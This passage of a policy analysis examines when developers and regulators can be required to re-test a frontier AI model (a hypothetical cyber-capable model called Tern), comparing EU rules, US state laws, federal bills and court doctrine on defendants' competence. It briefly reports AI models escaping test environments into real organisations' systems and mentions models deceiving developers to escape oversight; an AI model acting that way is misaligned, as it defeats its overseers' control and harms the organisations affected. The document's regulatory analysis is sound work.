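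The Code addresses one reason companies have for staying silent by stating in its preamble that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The preamble also notes that information about the causes is often scattered or lost by the time a company learns of an incident, so the Code encourages developers to keep records beforehand. It does not offer the same reassurance to a developer that updates its report because it has come to doubt its own tests, although a cautious lawyer might worry about that just as much.

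### "Materially" and "reasonable"

The chapter's long glossary defines "appropriate" and even "including", but not "materially", "reasonable grounds" or "a reasonable amount of time". The dispute over Tern could easily depend on what "materially" means.

Suppose the developer considers Tern dangerous if it can solve 30% of a set of realistic intrusion tasks, and applies a safety margin of 10 points, so it accepts any score below 20%. Tern scored 4% in March. The outside group reports that Tern solved 9 of 50 tasks of the same difficulty, or 18%. With only 50 tasks, the 95% range for Tern's true success rate runs from about 10% to 31%. Tern may therefore have already crossed even the 30% line, though the developer might call the change immaterial because 18% is still below the limit.

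A sensible definition would treat evidence as material if, assuming it is correct, it could change the decision that the risks are acceptable. The September report would qualify under this definition. The Code already requires developers to set measurable thresholds and justify their safety margins for the main risks, including cyberattacks, which is most of what is needed to apply the definition.

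Measure 7.6 also sets the standard for re-evaluation at "grounds to believe" rather than the lower "grounds to suspect". The drafters used a lower standard for incidents, which developers must report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to the harm. The higher standard matters less than it might, since the evidence only has to weaken the justification. Still, "suspect" would have been better, because a test is a small burden compared with the possible harm.

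The drafters give no direct reason for leaving these terms open. They write that because AI is developing so quickly, readers should interpret the Code according to its purpose, and they recommend that the AI Office issue continuing guidance and review the text regularly, for example every two years. By March 2025, they had also decided against fixed performance targets. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left them out and made the reporting duties more precise instead.

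Flexible wording is reasonable for a Code that has to cover evidence nobody has seen yet. A fixed trigger, such as a 10-point rise on a named benchmark, would soon be out of date. But guidance with worked examples would keep the flexibility and make it harder for a developer to dismiss a report like the one on Tern.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. These duties apply to a finished system with a particular use, whereas the Code's safety chapter applies to the general-purpose model the system is built on. A recruitment product built on Tern might come under these duties, but Tern itself would not come under them just because it can break into computers.

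Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check whether it still complies with the Act. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that the system does not comply must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

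In some ways these duties are stricter than the Code, because they bind every provider of such a system and require immediate action. But neither article expressly requires a new evaluation. A provider whose recruitment software seemed to reject too many older applicants would probably have to test it to find out why, though it could instead withdraw the software without testing it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, and the first will not apply until December 2027.

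### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. All three laws follow the same basic template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, 10 times the EU's threshold, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

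California was the first to impose such duties, in a law enacted in September 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text as *California SB 53* (2025). A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one.

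These duties don't require a developer to retest an unchanged model because of new evidence. Even when a model changes, the developer has a lot of control over whether a new report is required. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in the codified version on Public.Law, requires the developer's own framework to describe how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need one.

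New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has almost the same duties as California's law for frameworks and new or modified models. The main difference for developers is that they have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

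Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for the bill (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the audits start in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents, bars them from having a financial interest in the developer, and forbids the developer from making payment depend on the result.

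Other states also considered requiring audits. An earlier version of California's bill would have required them from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's lawmakers also dropped audits from their final text, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

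The Illinois audit checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. An auditor could find that Tern's developer had promised to investigate outside reports and then ignored one. The law does not require the auditor to test Tern, and the audit could come almost a year after the outside report.

| Rule | New evidence about an unchanged model | Developer changes the model | Incident reports | Outside scrutiny |
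|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | New risk assessment, with new tests where the old ones no longer fit | New assessment before release if the change is material | 2 to 15 days | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California | No specific duty | Published report if the change is substantial | 15 days | No required audit |
| New York | No specific duty | Published report if the change is substantial | 72 hours | No required audit |
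| Illinois | No specific duty | Published report if the change is substantial | 72 hours | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |

The September report on Tern would not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because nobody has suffered harm. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape oversight, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to another State Assembly committee analysis. Even the Hugging Face breach might not have qualified, since it injured nobody and probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage. That would depend on whether the models'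 escape from the test environment counted as deceiving OpenAI.

The state laws can still put indirect pressure on a developer to test again. All three prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. If Tern's developer kept telling customers in October that Tern was no help to intruders, without investigating the September report, it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. It could avoid this problem by saying nothing further about Tern's risks.

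The laws also require large developers to follow their own frameworks. In New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties are small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but they would make a promise to retest a model on credible outside evidence legally enforceable. The laws don't require developers to make this promise, and a developer that makes it can later remove it by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

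## When a regulator can order an evaluation

If Tern's developer reads the September report and decides that it gives no reasonable grounds for concern, someone outside the company, in practice a regulator, has to be able to overrule that decision and have the model tested. A developer can rerun a test on one engineer's hunch, but a regulator must write down its grounds and may have to defend them in court. The regulator also doesn't hold the model, so the law has to give it access.

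The power also needs limits, because officials could use it against a company the government dislikes. Developers have some reason to worry about this. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Trump administration ended a standoff by lifting export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A regulator should need less evidence to order a test of a model than to order its developer to stop selling it, because a test costs the developer far less. In the earlier example, testing Tern was worthwhile once the chance that it was dangerous reached about 1%, while withdrawing it without a test made sense only above about 13%. A regulator that can only ask questions or shut a model down has no good option when the chance falls between those figures.

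### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, several powers over general-purpose models. The table is based on the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Article | Step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists sends the AI Office an alert | The panel has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
| 91 | The Commission asks the developer for information | Anything beyond the documents the Act already requires must be necessary for checking compliance |
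| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | The information was insufficient to check compliance, or the office is investigating systemic risks |
| 93 | The Commission requests mitigations | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission requests that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate |

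Article 92 matters most for Tern. If the AI Office is only checking whether the developer has complied with the Act, it must ask for information first and can test the model if the answers are not enough. If it is investigating systemic risk, it can test the model without asking first. The Act mentions an alert from the scientists as a typical reason for such an investigation, but does not require one or set a level of evidence.

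The office must first consult a board of national representatives and give the developer reasons for requesting access. It can then run the test itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't mention access to a version of the model without safeguards, though "other technical means" is probably broad enough to cover it. Because the regulator chooses the test, the developer can't choose a weak one. But the regulator then needs people who can run agent software as well as the outside group did.

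The scientists can issue an alert if they have reason to suspect a risk. This is a lower standard than the "grounds to believe" that oblige a developer to act under the Code of Practice, so the September report could justify an alert even if the developer was right that the Code did not yet require it to act.

Tern would normally stay on sale during the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigations only if an evaluation has raised serious concern, but it can request withdrawal, which is much harsher, if that is necessary and appropriate. Taken literally, this odd wording could let the Commission request a withdrawal without testing the model. EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal.

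National authorities have a separate power over finished AI systems, such as the recruitment product built on Tern. Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, whereas the AI Office may choose not to act. But the authority checks whether the system complies with the Act, and fewer of the Act's rules apply to a recruitment product until the postponed high-risk duties take effect.

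### Questions before tests

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its most prominent case concerns the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic, whose Claude models got into three organisations' systems during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) blames the Claude incidents on a faulty set-up at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, which gave the models real internet access instead of a simulation.

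Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called a meeting of the scientific panel on October 9. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the AI Office followed the panel's advice and asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. The Commission had already learned of the incidents from the news, so the panel's job was easier than spotting a danger like Tern's in a research paper.

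KultureGeek reports that the Commission sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on November 24. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. It has therefore not ordered a test of either company's models in this case.

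Asking first is sensible here because the companies hold the logs and the main question is what they did, but it is slow. Four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the replies, and in that time OpenAI released a more capable model, Astra. Some of the delay was unavoidable because the Commission's powers began only in August. The same pace would still be a serious problem for Tern, where intruders could download the outside group's software on the day it appeared.

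The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply. Some lawyers believe that it covers only models already on the market and exempts research. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. In the official's view, this happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this interpretation to lead to the first court disputes over the Act. If the Commission wins, its powers would cover some models that only their developer can use.

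### Canada's ministerial audits

Canada's government proposed a different design in June 2022. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order an audit if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken the rules for AI systems. The company would have carried out the audit itself or hired an independent auditor. The act was part of Bill C-27, which lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

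Canadian courts had interpreted "reasonable grounds to believe" in cases like *Mugesera*, so companies and officials would have had precedents to argue from. But the grounds had to concern a breach of the law. Tern's developer may have followed every rule in March and still been wrong about its model, and a minister would then have had to argue that the failure to respond to the September report was itself a breach. Under a separate power, the minister could order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it created a serious risk of imminent harm. A lawful product that might be dangerous, but not imminently, could easily have gone untested under both powers.

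### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Tam's *United States* reports that American federal policy still relies mostly on voluntary measures and that none of the bills that would change this has become law. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to set up a scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

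The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed in the US House in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license outside firms called independent verification organizations. Each "very large" developer would have to hire one to assess it continuously and report at least every six months. A developer is very large if, over the past three years, it had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

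Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment "at any time" after determining that it is necessary to reproduce or validate earlier findings, check that the developer has fixed a known problem, or monitor significant changes in risk. The bill gives a critical safety incident and a substantial modification only as examples of the last purpose, so new evidence about an unchanged model can be enough.

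Intruders can now get software that did not exist in March, so the risk has changed. Tern's developer might object that the risk did not change in September, since Tern had the same abilities all along and only people's knowledge of them improved. Even if the developer were right, the Under Secretary could order the new assessment to validate the March results if a verifier had relied on them.

An assessment under this bill reviews the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations. It does not have to include a new test of the model, but in practice it often would. The verifier has a right to access the developer's systems and unredacted records, and it could hardly reproduce a finding about intrusion skill without running the model. The bill would be clearer if it explicitly allowed the Under Secretary to order a model evaluation.

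The bill requires no particular level of evidence for such an order, and the Under Secretary doesn't have to give reasons or hear the developer first. That is proportionate because a test costs little, but an official could abuse the power by ordering one assessment after another from a company that had criticised the government. Requiring a short written statement of the facts that raised the suspicion would make such abuse harder, while delaying a justified order by perhaps a day. A developer that refused an order could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day and a court injunction.

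### The verifier's own duty to speak up

If new information, such as the September report, convinces a verifier that its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it must send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days. If Tern's verifier takes 10 days to reproduce the break-ins, the government hears about them by day 17. The developer then has until day 24 to tell the verifier what it will do, the verifier gives its opinion on those plans by day 31, and the developer sends its response to the Under Secretary by day 38. In the earlier example under the EU's Code, the AI Office would receive the developer's updated report after about seven weeks.

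As under the Code, the weak point is how the process starts. The seven days begin only when the verifier decides, and the bill sets no deadline for that decision. But the verifier has a strong reason to look for problems. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. Losing the licence would end the verifier's business in this field, and that threat should partly offset the developer's power to choose its verifier.

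These provisions cover models that a developer uses only internally, and the bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. An incident like the Hugging Face breach would therefore probably count, although it might not have under the state laws.

The main gap is that the Under Secretary could not order an extra assessment of smaller developers. A company with $4 billion in revenue over three years, for example, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, but it would have no verifier. The Commerce Secretary could still issue an emergency order suspending any developer's model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

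### Orders that stop a model

Under section 8 of the bill as introduced, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis.

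| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Latest decision on a request made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses if the Secretary has not issued a final one |
| 135 | Latest date on which a final order can lapse, unless the Secretary renews it |

A final order lasts 90 days. Each renewal can last up to another 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the developer asks for a hearing early, the provisional order may end sooner, because it lapses seven days after the decision. A developer that applied on day 2 would get a decision by day 32 and could be free of the order by day 39. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

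The Secretary must show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. Until a final order replaces a provisional one, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. They can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Violating either kind of order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to up to 10 years in prison. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by retraining the model slightly and giving it a new name.

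These orders would work well with the power to order an assessment, though the bill does not connect the two. The Secretary could restrict Tern's intrusion features on day 0 while the Under Secretary orders an assessment that includes a new test. A 20-business-day evaluation, like the one in the earlier EU example, would fit within the 45 days. The restriction order has to state the conditions for lifting it, and a clean result from a well-designed test could be one of them.

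It is harder to say whether Tern would qualify. The bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk as California's law, and defines an imminent one as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, that definition requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require the catastrophe to be close. A developer would argue for the ordinary meaning of "imminent", under which one report about practice networks would probably not be enough.

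The bill excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it, so Tern's developer could also argue that the outside group's software was responsible. Running the same software with a weaker model would be a fair test. If the weaker model fails where Tern succeeds, Tern is contributing materially.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government therefore could not avoid the deadlines and hearings by using export controls instead.

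### The revised FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The original bill would have stopped states from adding duties in the areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan's new version would keep state laws that protect people more and override only the weaker ones, according to a November 19 summary reported by Broadband Breakfast. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

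*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by early December for regulating the most advanced models: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on independent verifiers, so it may well have kept the power to order an extra assessment.

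Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval before release does not by itself address evidence that emerges later, but a licensing system could be very useful for re-evaluation if the regulator can suspend approval or make it depend on new tests.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. If those evaluators stayed after release, they could rerun the March tests with the outside group's software the week it appeared, without requesting access. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Hashim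 and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Only the emergency orders would be available almost immediately, so for well over a year the government could halt models without yet having the bill's system for testing them.

Two narrower bills would not help with Tern. One of them, the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would have the National Security Agency review a model before its first release and again before the developer deploys a substantially modified version. New evidence about an unchanged model would not start a review. MeriTalk reports that the review would take 30 days, that it could be extended by another 30, and that the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

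The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order the company to slow or shut down the system, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Nobody has attacked anyone with Tern, so there would be nothing to report. After an attack, the bill would let the department stop the model, but Broadband Breakfast mentions no power to have it tested. The bill would also require forensic records to be preserved, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, and those records could help whoever does test the model.

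| Proposal | Can new evidence about an unchanged model lead to an ordered test? | Who decides | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes, for very large developers | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Model stays available unless the Secretary issues an emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Probably, through independent verifiers | Commerce Department | Government can block a dangerous model |
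| MONITOR Act | Unclear, as approval comes before release | Commerce Department | Government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Plausibly, through evaluators inside the company | Commerce Department | Emergency halt for serious and immediate danger |
| American AI Security Act | No | National Security Agency, under Commerce rules | Unchanged model stays available |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, but an incident can lead to a shutdown | Homeland Security Department | Slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
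| Anthropic's leaked draft | Unclear, as outside evaluators assess models | A federal court, on whether to block the model | Model stays available until the court rules |

### An agency or a court

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, gives judges the final decision on whether to block a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

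A president would find it harder to pressure a judge than a department, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". But judges are rarely experts in agent software, and Tern would remain on sale while they learned. The draft also requires the court to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

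The draft's outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the original FRONTIER Act, such an evaluator could lose its licence. Without that threat, Tern's evaluator would have little incentive to tell its client that the March tests were too weak.

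Court approval makes more sense for a long suspension than for a test or a brief restriction. A regulator could order a test on its own authority, restrict the model for a few weeks if the danger seemed urgent, and go to a judge only if it wanted to keep the model off the market after seeing the results. The original FRONTIER Act comes close to this, although the developer would have to bring the case and the court would defer to the Secretary.

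On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of possible legislation that is tougher than the company's earlier position. It includes independent safety testing, government authority to block models deemed unsafe, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. It would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or starts using it internally. The effect on a model already on sale, like Tern, would depend largely on whether the evaluators could demand a new test or only recommend one.

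## How courts act on doubt about a defendant's competence

American judges often have to decide whether a doubt about a defendant's competence is serious enough to justify an examination. A defendant is competent to stand trial if he or she can currently understand the proceedings and help in the defence, and a court may not try an incompetent defendant. A judge needs little evidence to start an inquiry but more to reach a finding. A regulator deciding what to do about Tern could use the same two thresholds. The cases and the statute concern only people, and the comparison with AI models is this reference's own.

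### A test of present ability

The test of competence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dusky v. United States* (1960). Prosecutors had charged Milton Dusky with taking a girl across state lines and raping her, according to the *AAPL Practice Resource for the Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation of Competence* (2018), a guide for psychiatrists who examine defendants. Psychiatric evidence indicated that he had schizophrenia and could not properly assist his lawyer, partly because he believed someone was framing him. The trial judge still found him competent because he knew where he was and remembered some events.

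The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. A defendant must have "sufficient present ability" to consult a lawyer with a reasonable degree of rational understanding, and must understand the proceedings rationally as well as factually. The justices doubted that anyone could establish what Dusky's condition had been more than a year earlier, so they ordered a new hearing on his present competence, and a new trial if he was found competent.

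The *AAPL Practice Resource* notes that the competence test concerns ability rather than willingness. A defendant who could work with a lawyer but refuses can still be competent. Testers draw the same distinction when they account for an AI model's refusals.

### The judge's duty to ask

In 1959, an Illinois judge convicted Theodore Robinson of murdering his common-law wife. Four witnesses had described a long history of disturbed behaviour. Robinson had heard voices, spent time in a psychiatric hospital, and killed his infant son before trying to kill himself. The prosecution answered with an agreed statement from a doctor who had examined him two or three months before the trial and thought he could cooperate with his lawyer. Robinson's lawyer had questioned his sanity throughout but had not demanded a competence hearing, so Illinois argued that Robinson had waived his right to one.

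In *Pate v. Robinson* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that Robinson had given up his right to a competence hearing, because it is contradictory to claim that a man may be incompetent and yet knowingly gave up that right. Illinois law required the judge to hold a hearing on his own initiative once the evidence raised a "bona fide doubt" about competence, and the Court held that his failure to do so had denied Robinson a fair trial. Neither Robinson's apparent alertness when he spoke to the judge nor a doctor's earlier opinion could replace a hearing.

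Like that opinion, Tern's March evaluation is still evidence, but it is six months old and the September report contradicts it. Tern's good behaviour with ordinary customers would not refute the report either, since few of them ask it to break into anything.

Robinson could not waive his competence hearing because waiving it required the competence that was in doubt. The competence of Tern's developer is not in doubt, but the developer still should not be able to waive a re-evaluation, because the people whom intruders might attack with Tern have not agreed to take that risk.

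The judge's duty is also stricter than most regulators' powers. The EU's AI Office may decline to evaluate a model even when the evidence is good, but a judge with a real doubt must inquire. Higher courts enforce this duty, which is why Illinois had to retry Robinson within a reasonable time or release him. If a regulator wrongly ignored the September report, Tern would stay on sale. A law could correct this by giving anyone who submits credible evidence the right to a written answer that a court can review.

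### Weak signs and changes during a trial

James Drope went on trial in Missouri in 1969 for the rape of his wife. His lawyer had asked for a delay for a psychiatric examination and attached a report describing Drope as very neurotic and depressed, but the judge refused. Drope's wife testified that he sometimes rolled down the stairs when he did not get his way, and that he had tried to choke her the Sunday before the trial. On the second day, Drope shot himself. The trial continued while he was in hospital, and the jury convicted him. The judge later reasoned that a man who shot himself to avoid his trial must have known what was going on.

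In *Drope v. Missouri* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the Missouri courts had considered each sign of incompetence separately and given too little weight to all of them together. Irrational behaviour, demeanour at trial and earlier medical opinions are all relevant, and any one of them may be enough to require further inquiry in some circumstances. There is no fixed list of signs. Even when a defendant is competent at the start, the judge must "always be alert" to signs of a change.

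A regulator should add up weak evidence about a model in the same way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Tern is dangerous, and two independent signs appear, each twice as likely if it is dangerous as if it is safe. One sign raises the chance to about 2.0%, and both raise it to about 3.9%. In the earlier example, the weaker test was worth running once the chance reached about 2.4%, so it would take both signs to justify it. Two articles about the same experiment would count as only one sign.

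Courts must stay alert during a trial because a defendant's mind can deteriorate. That duty needs some adjustment for Tern, since only the software around the model has changed. Tern's present ability therefore has to mean what it can do with the tools available now.

The justices held that Missouri should have suspended the trial until psychiatrists had examined Drope, partly because neither the judge nor Drope's lawyer could observe him while he was in hospital. They accepted that finishing a trial before inquiring into the defendant's competence may have advantages if the defendant is present and the inquiry is quick. By analogy, a developer has a better case for keeping Tern on sale during the test if it can monitor customers' use for attempted intrusions than if customers run Tern on their own computers.

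When courts set a low threshold for ordering evaluations, many competent defendants are evaluated. The Missouri judge estimated that almost 75% of defendants sent for psychiatric examination were found competent, and he complained that lawyers often asked for examinations merely to cause delay. These are one judge's impressions from half a century ago, but the *AAPL Practice Resource* also accepts that many competent defendants may have to undergo evaluation so that courts do not try an incompetent one.

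Clean results would probably be even more common for AI models. If each model a regulator ordered to be tested had a 3% chance of being dangerous, about 97 in 100 would be safe. Developers would cite those 97 as proof that the rule was wasteful, even though, on the earlier figures, testing was the cheapest option when the chance of danger was 3%.

A court that skips a competence inquiry often cannot make up for it later. The U.S. Supreme Court sent Dusky's case back for a new hearing, and it later refused to let Illinois or Missouri reconstruct a defendant's condition from about six years before. An AI model is easier to assess after the fact, because testers can run an exact copy of the version in question years later. They need its weights, settings and agent software, so a re-evaluation rule should require the developer to keep all three.

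### Reasonable cause, examination and finding

Federal courts follow section 4241 of the U.S. Code's *Offenders with Mental Disease or Defect*. Either side can ask for a competence hearing at any time between the start of the prosecution and sentencing. The judge must hold one, even if neither side asks, when there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the defendant "may presently" be incompetent because of a mental disease or defect. Before the hearing, the judge may order a psychiatrist or psychologist to examine the defendant and write a report. If the judge finds after the hearing that the defendant is more likely than not incompetent, the defendant goes to a hospital for treatment.

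| Stage | Standard in federal court | Counterpart for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the inquiry | Reasonable cause to believe that the defendant may be incompetent | Reasonable grounds to think that the safety justification may have failed |
| Examination | No separate standard, as the judge may order one before the hearing | A test designed around the specific doubt |
| Finding | Incompetence is more likely than not | A decision on whether the justification still holds |

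The word "may" considerably lowers the first threshold. A judge needs cause to believe only that the defendant may be incompetent, not that he or she is. In *Nicks v. U.S.* (1992), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, similarly required a hearing when there are reasonable grounds to conclude that the defendant may not be competent. The EU's Code of Practice instead requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been" materially undermined. Changing this to "may have been" would bring the Code close to the American standard for opening an inquiry, and the September report would then clearly meet the revised standard.

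A judge who applied the first threshold too strictly could decide a defendant's competence without an examination. In *United States v. Kenneth Eugene McEachern*, a federal appeals court warned that a trial court would be indirectly ruling on competence if it weighed the reasons for doubt against other facts and then refused an examination. The case arose under an earlier version of the statute, which made an examination compulsory on a proper request.

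Tern's developer would probably argue at this stage that the outside group's practice networks were too easy. A regulator should not try to settle that before ordering a test, because the test can include harder networks. A quick attempt to reproduce the group's result is acceptable before ordering the test, since it produces new evidence.

The judge, not the examiner, decides whether the defendant is competent, and hears competing opinions when psychiatrists disagree. An evaluator could likewise report what Tern did and how certain the result is, and leave the decision about restrictions to the regulator. The evaluator would then have less reason to soften a result to protect the developer.

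American law limits what else the government can do with the results. Under section 4241, a finding that the defendant is competent is not admissible at the trial for the offence. The *AAPL Practice Resource* describes a related case, *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), in which a psychiatrist examined a murder defendant for competence and later testified, based on that examination, that the man would be violent again. The jury chose the death penalty, but the Supreme Court overturned the sentence, partly because the psychiatrist had not warned the defendant that prosecutors could use his answers this way.

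A complete ban on further use of the test result would make no sense for Tern, since the test is meant to decide what to do about the model. But a narrower law could let the regulator restrict Tern on the basis of a bad result, without letting it treat the result by itself as proof that the developer had been negligent in March. The developer would then have less reason to resist the test.

### Who bears the burden of proof

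A competence hearing can end without a clear answer, so the law has to settle in advance which side loses if it does. Teofilo Medina, whom California had charged with three murders, had a six-day competence hearing. Of six experts, one called him incompetent, three thought he was competent or leaned that way, and two gave no opinion. California law presumed him competent unless he proved that he was more likely incompetent than not, and the jury found him competent.

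The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medina v. California* (1992) allowed states to require defendants who claim incompetence to prove it. The majority reasoned that the burden of proof changes the outcome only when the evidence on each side is equally strong. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the result, added that defendants would have less incentive to cooperate with psychiatrists if prosecutors had to prove competence, because an inconclusive examination would then help the defence. In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun replied that the state often has better access to evidence. Medina had spent more than a year and a half in jail before the hearing, and staff had watched him every 15 minutes while he was in a padded cell.

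The two justices disagreed about Medina, but both their arguments would put the burden of proof on Tern's developer. The developer has the model, the March results and the records of use. If the regulator had to prove its case, the developer would also benefit from an inconclusive test, and could make that result more likely by giving the testers poor access.

Federal courts disagree about who bears the burden of proof under section 4241. The Supreme Court has written that the accused bears it, but Kinney reports in the *UC Davis Law Review* that some appeals courts place it on the government.

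Oklahoma went further than California and required defendants to prove incompetence by "clear and convincing" evidence, which means a probability well above 50%. Judges considered the competence of one murder defendant, Cooper, five times. On the first day of his trial, he talked to an imaginary spirit and said he feared that his lawyer wanted to kill him. A psychologist found him incompetent. The judge did not dispute the diagnosis but ruled that Cooper had not met the standard, and Cooper was tried and sentenced to death.

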